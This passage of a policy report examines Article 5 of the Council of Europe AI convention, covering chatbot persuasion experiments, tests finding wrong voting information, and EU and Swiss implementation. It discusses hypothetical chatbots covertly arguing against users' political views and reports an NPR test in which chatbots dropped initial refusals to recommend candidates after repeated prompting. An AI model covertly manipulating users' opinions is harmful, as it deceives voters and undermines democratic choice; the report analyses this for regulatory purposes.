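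The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument. That seems right for the average user. The result is less reassuring when a company has hundreds of millions of users, since a one-point shift across all of them could exceed the margin in a close race. But the experiment measured opinions on one policy, and people who change their opinion do not always change their vote.

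There is still little sign of AI's persuasive effect outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies have had such a powerful tool, its results should be visible in real politics by now, and they are not. The argument has force against claims of mass persuasion but is weaker against claims of covert persuasion, which is designed to be hard to observe.

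Whether Article 5 covers any of this depends on what it means to form an opinion "freely". In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On that basis, a chatbot that openly makes an accurate case for a policy leaves its user free, however persuasive it is, and a government that restricted it would be interfering with public debate. Article 5 much more plausibly covers a chatbot that invents its facts or hides that it is working against the user's views.

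If a ministry ordered the covert arguments to help the government win an election, both paragraphs of Article 5 would apply. If a company chose to include them, the second paragraph could cover the chatbot's design, though each state may decide how it deals with private firms. The arguments would be hard to detect because users may notice nothing. A regulator would have to test the chatbot or see its instructions, and Article 5 does not give any regulator the power to do either.

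### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots can also harm an election unintentionally. For the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven AI services before the American midterm elections of November 2026. McQue (2026) reported on the study for the public radio network NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of her report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

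Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that the testers had partly used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this with the web version and found similar results.

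NPR ran its own, smaller test on races in New York. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three more prompts, including one saying the user was in a hurry, four of them gave lists of suitable candidates to a liberal and a conservative test voter. OpenAI said the test did not represent how people use ChatGPT, and Anthropic said requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. Bot Mutiny also cautions that NPR used few prompts and that nobody knows how often real voters get such answers.

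Other tests found similar faults. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. In May, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. The error rates are not comparable because the researchers asked different questions.

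These tests do not show how many people lost their vote, or whether the same people would have done better with a search engine. Chatbots did rather well on another task, debunking false narratives about three-quarters of the time in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). One expert said a teacher would be delighted if students using ordinary search did as well.

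The United States has signed the treaty, but Article 5 would bind it only after ratification. In a country that is a party, the first paragraph would hardly apply to an honest mistake, since it concerns the use of AI "to undermine" democracy. The second paragraph lacks that wording and protects people's participation in public debate as part of a wider duty to protect democratic processes. A government could reasonably read it as covering false voting instructions, and might require companies to test their chatbots before an election or to send questions about voting to the official website. Voluntary arrangements may not be enough, since Schaul and Duncan found significant errors even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships to supply their chatbots with reliable election information.

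Schneider's question about truth is also easiest to answer in this case. The law sets the voter registration deadline, so a state can correct a chatbot about it without telling the media what to think.

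## How the European Union and Switzerland are carrying out the duty

Article 5 did not yet bind anyone in late October 2026, when the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification for the Council of Europe convention. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect three to four months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states.

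The EU's ratification does not count towards the three that the second condition requires from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. All 27 EU states are members, but they do not plan to ratify separately. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), by which the EU's governments approved the treaty, only the EU becomes a party. The three must therefore come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, including Switzerland, Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

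At the April 2026 meeting of CDNET, the committee that succeeded the CAI, delegates from Moldova, a Council of Europe member, and from non-members Canada and Israel described efforts to speed up ratification. The meeting's draft minutes, *Projet de rapport de réunion* (Council of Europe, 2026), give no dates.

### The EU relies on laws it already had

The EU wrote no new law for the convention. Its decision provides for implementation "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. Its examples of other law include the Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms, and a 2024 regulation on political advertising. The treaty lets parties "adopt or maintain" measures, so the EU can rely on existing laws. But the EU did not design these laws around Article 5, and they cover its requirements unevenly.

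The AI Act comes closest to carrying out the duty in its list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems intended to influence an election result or the way people vote, and systems that help judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. Developers of these systems must manage the risks, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A sentencing program would be on the list whether or not anyone meant to weaken the courts, so the EU avoids the doubt that the convention's Article 5 leaves about unintended effects.

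The election category is narrower because it depends on a system's purpose. A general-purpose chatbot that gives voters the wrong registration deadline is not intended to influence their vote, so the category normally doesn't cover it. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess systemic risks. These could include mass manipulation, but the assessment would address a wrong deadline only indirectly. Under the high-risk rules, developers also have to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but they could do so conscientiously without considering how a system affects the courts as a whole.

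These high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses in elections and courts. With a delay that long, the rules would not yet apply during the French presidential election of April 2027. The delay probably would not breach Article 5 even if the treaty were in force, since the EU has other measures for protecting elections and Article 5 sets no timetable.

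One of those measures is a ban in the AI Act that has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that covertly argues against its users' political views uses deception, but the harm is much harder to show if such arguments move opinion as little as they did in the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla.

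The AI Act's labelling rules are closer to Article 8 of the convention than to Article 5, but they also help voters. Companies that build generative AI must mark its output in a way software can detect, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The original start date was also 2 August 2026, though the Commission proposed giving companies with generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. A campaign firm that released a faked recording of a candidate without a label would break the disclosure rule, but a private person who made the same recording at home would not, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

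### Platforms and political advertisements

The Digital Services Act probably does more for public debate than the AI Act. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, how their services could harm civic discourse and elections. They must also reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. These rules already apply and fit the convention's duty to look for risks early.

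The Digital Services Act also partly addresses Schneider's question about who decides what is true, because no ministry has to rule on a politician's claim. A platform can reduce the risk by, for example, slowing the spread of content from fake accounts or directing users to the election authority. But the company, rather than the state, chooses among these measures. The act covers a chatbot in this way only if the service counts as a very large platform or search engine.

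The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, restricts microtargeting. Advertisers must disclose who paid for a political advertisement and whether they targeted it. They may target people online only with data that those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to share for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion, ethnic origin or political opinions. The treaty has no rule on microtargeting. The regulation doesn't stop a chatbot from tailoring an argument to the person it is talking to, unless the argument counts as advertising.

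A harder problem is that the EU alone answers for duties that fall largely to its member states, which run their own elections and courts. If a member government used AI to steer cases away from independent judges, the AI Act could apply to the system. But the EU, not that government, would have to answer to the other parties to the convention, even though it has limited power over how any country organises its courts.

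The Council of the European Union instructed the Commission not to discuss or take a position on AI for national security when the treaty's parties meet. If an intelligence service forged a recording to influence a vote, the Commission could not discuss it there, even though the treaty exempts national security activities only if they respect democratic institutions.

### Norway, Ukraine and private companies

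The treaty offers two routes for covering private companies, and the first declarations include both. Norway declared at signature that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations, including Article 5, to private actors. Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures" but did not list any. It also excluded its territory under Russian occupation until it regains control.

Like Norway, the EU will apply the obligations to private actors, in its case those that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, but it will do so through the AI Act. Its declaration adds only that other EU laws "may also apply". This is a little awkward for Article 5, because the rules on platforms and political advertisements are in those other laws.

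Formally, a campaign firm in Oslo will have to respect the treaty's principles, while one in Kyiv will face whatever measures the Ukrainian government considers appropriate. The difference may be small in practice, because Norway's declaration contains no specific rules for firms and Ukraine could still pass a strict law. Neither country had ratified the treaty by late October 2026. The other 18 signatories, including Switzerland, had made no declaration.

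### Switzerland's draft is late

The Swiss government, the Federal Council, decided on 12 February 2025 to ratify the convention, and the minister Albert Rösti signed it on 27 March. The government had considered modelling its implementation on the EU's AI Act but decided against it. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice, which is drafting the law, describes the chosen approach in *Comment mettre en œuvre la convention du Conseil de l’Europe sur l’IA* (2025) as a pragmatic middle way, with principle-based rules that are less detailed than the EU's. The rules will apply mainly to public bodies.

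The original instructions, summarised in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence*, were to put a bill out for public consultation by the end of 2026. The consultation will now begin in spring 2027, according to the Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, published on 28 October 2026. The government must then evaluate the responses, revise the bill and take it through parliament, so Switzerland is unlikely to be among the first five to ratify unless the others also take a long time.

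The delay affects democracy less than it affects other subjects, because the bill was never going to contain much about democracy. The Chancellery's summary lists transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision as the bill's main topics. Democracy is missing because the government's lawyers think Swiss law already does most of what Article 5 requires.

### What Swiss law already does for elections

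The lawyers set out their reasons in *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), a Swiss Federal Office of Justice briefing for some 60 experts who met in October 2025. They read Article 5 as leaving states wide discretion and as deliberately open, so that it can cover threats nobody has thought of yet. They concluded that the law did not need to change immediately.

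Their best evidence is Article 34 of the Swiss constitution, which guarantees that voters can form their will freely and express it without distortion. Courts can annul a vote that violates this guarantee. The authorities can also issue an official correction when obviously false information could seriously affect the result. If a faked recording is released two days before a vote, these remedies are more useful than anything in the convention, although a correction has to reach the people who heard the recording, and an annulment requires a second vote.

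Swiss authorities publicly correct false information in a narrow set of cases, which also complicates Schneider's statement in Vilnius that the Swiss state could not possibly tell the media what is right or wrong. His point about the media still holds, because the authorities add their own statement to the debate and need not order a newspaper to withdraw anything. But his choice between a state that regulates truth and one that stays out of it omits public correction.

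Other Swiss laws deal with parts of the problem. The criminal code punishes offences against the popular will, such as election fraud. It also punishes the misuse of another person's identity to harm them or gain an unlawful advantage, which can cover deepfakes. A candidate can also sue under the civil code's protection of personality. Data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive and requires more transparency when someone uses high-risk profiling to target voters.

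The same briefing reveals gaps in Swiss law. Switzerland prohibits political advertising on radio and television but has no rules for it online, where microtargeting happens. The duty to assess risks in advance applies only to the processing of personal data, so it would not cover a bot network that spreads invented stories without using such data. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice accepts that this assessment is not enough to meet Article 16 of the convention. It also lists the labelling of AI-generated content as an open problem for people's ability to form opinions freely.

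"Largely covered" is therefore fair for fraud, annulment and personal attacks, but generous for online campaigning. A separate bill on large online platforms, which the government gave to the Federal Office of Communications, where Schneider works, may provide part of the remedy. The plans include more transparency, procedures for reporting hate speech and ways for users to appeal. Because the bill is not part of the work on the convention, anyone who judges Swiss compliance by the AI bill alone will miss it.

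### Which Swiss companies would have duties?

The Swiss Federal Office of Justice expects looser rules for companies than for public bodies, because fundamental rights in Switzerland mainly bind the state. Thouvenin, a law professor in Zurich, goes further in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz* (2026), arguing that Switzerland has to apply the treaty to private actors in only two situations. The first is where a fundamental right directly binds them, which he thinks is true only of equal pay for women and men. The second is where their activities affect the functioning of democracy, which he thinks will probably happen only with the media and large communication platforms.

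If Thouvenin is right, democracy is the main reason for the convention to apply to Swiss companies at all. But his list of companies looks too short. A small campaign firm that clones a candidate's voice is neither a news organisation nor a platform, yet it can affect a vote directly. A chatbot that answers questions about a referendum may not be a communication platform either. He argues more convincingly that a general duty to explain how every private AI system works would restrict economic freedom and endanger trade secrets without a sufficiently specific public interest. A duty to label synthetic political recordings would be much easier to justify.

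Participants at the October meeting wanted large platforms and technology companies to have clear duties to label content and disclose their algorithms. Their report stresses that these views are not the government's and may not be representative. The participants disagreed on how closely Switzerland should follow the EU.

So far the Swiss government has been quicker to produce voluntary measures. In February 2026 its advisers discussed industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards as ways to carry out the convention, according to *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). In October the Federal Office of Communications published a guide for associations and companies that want to write an AI code, along with an overview of measures in individual sectors. The treaty permits voluntary measures, and the guide may help a careful broadcaster, but a firm that sells forged recordings has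 no reason to adopt a code.

### Measuring harm to democracy

The Council of Europe offers states practical help through HUDERIA, its method for assessing the impact of AI systems. The CAI adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance that states can adapt when they carry out the treaty's duty to manage risk under Article 16.

An assessment has four parts. The people responsible for a system first collect information about its purpose, design and setting, and decide how closely to examine it. They then identify and consult the people it could affect. Next, they judge how serious, widespread, reversible and likely each possible harm is. Finally, they plan how to prevent or reduce the harms. They repeat the assessment when the system or its setting changes.

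A city might want a chatbot to answer questions about voting. A wrong deadline could cause someone to miss the vote, the same error could reach thousands of residents, and nobody could restore the lost votes after election day. The harm would rank high even if errors were rare, so the city might have the chatbot direct residents to an official page for every question about deadlines.

The method helps less when damage is spread thinly. A hospital can find the patients whom a diagnostic system affects, but a news feed that narrows public debate affects everybody a little, including people who never use it. An assessor can count the users who saw a false deadline but has no comparable way to count lost trust in the courts, and two honest assessors could reach very different ratings. At CDNET's April meeting, members asked for more attention to people whom a system affects indirectly. This would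 help if it brought voters and journalists into the consultation.

The rest of that meeting's work on HUDERIA covered roles in AI projects, public procurement, compatibility with other methods, and templates. The secretariat was also preparing a training programme on health. All of this could help a court or ministry buying software, but the agenda had no separate item on elections.

Switzerland will need a method of this kind because its data protection assessments don't go far enough. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice wants one that is precise enough to prevent harm but not so cumbersome that nobody uses it. It also wants to avoid duplicating existing assessments.

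### Twenty-seven votes

Once the treaty is in force, the Conference of the Parties will be able to recommend how to interpret Article 5 and consider amendments to it. Because the article specifies little, these recommendations could matter a good deal. The parties must first agree on rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months. The EU intends to ask for 27 votes, one for each member state.

If the treaty started with the EU and four other parties holding one vote each, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes. The Council of the European Union justifies the demand for 27 votes by citing the EU's weight in the Council of Europe. The other four would have good reason to object, and any one of them could block the plan because the rules must be adopted by consensus. In that case, the Commission is to propose letting the member states join alongside the EU. That might be better for Article 5,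 since the governments that run elections and courts would then answer for them directly.

### Disinformation

According to the Council of Europe minutes of CDNET's first meeting, the committee is preparing a study of AI trends that raise questions for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and will follow it with a report on long-term strategy. Members were interested in online hate speech, AI companions, neurotechnology and quantum computing, among other subjects. They did not take up a separate treaty on disinformation at the meeting, but work on disinformation could also come from the Council's steering committee on media, where Schneider has represented CDNET since April.

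A separate instrument could fill several gaps in Article 5. It could cover false information that people spread without AI, which is outside the convention. It could oblige states to act against operations on their territory that target a neighbour's election, and to have a procedure fast enough for the last days of a campaign. The drafters would face Schneider's objection to a treaty that makes the state the judge of truth, but they could avoid much of it by regulating only forged identities, hidden sponsors and false voting instructions.
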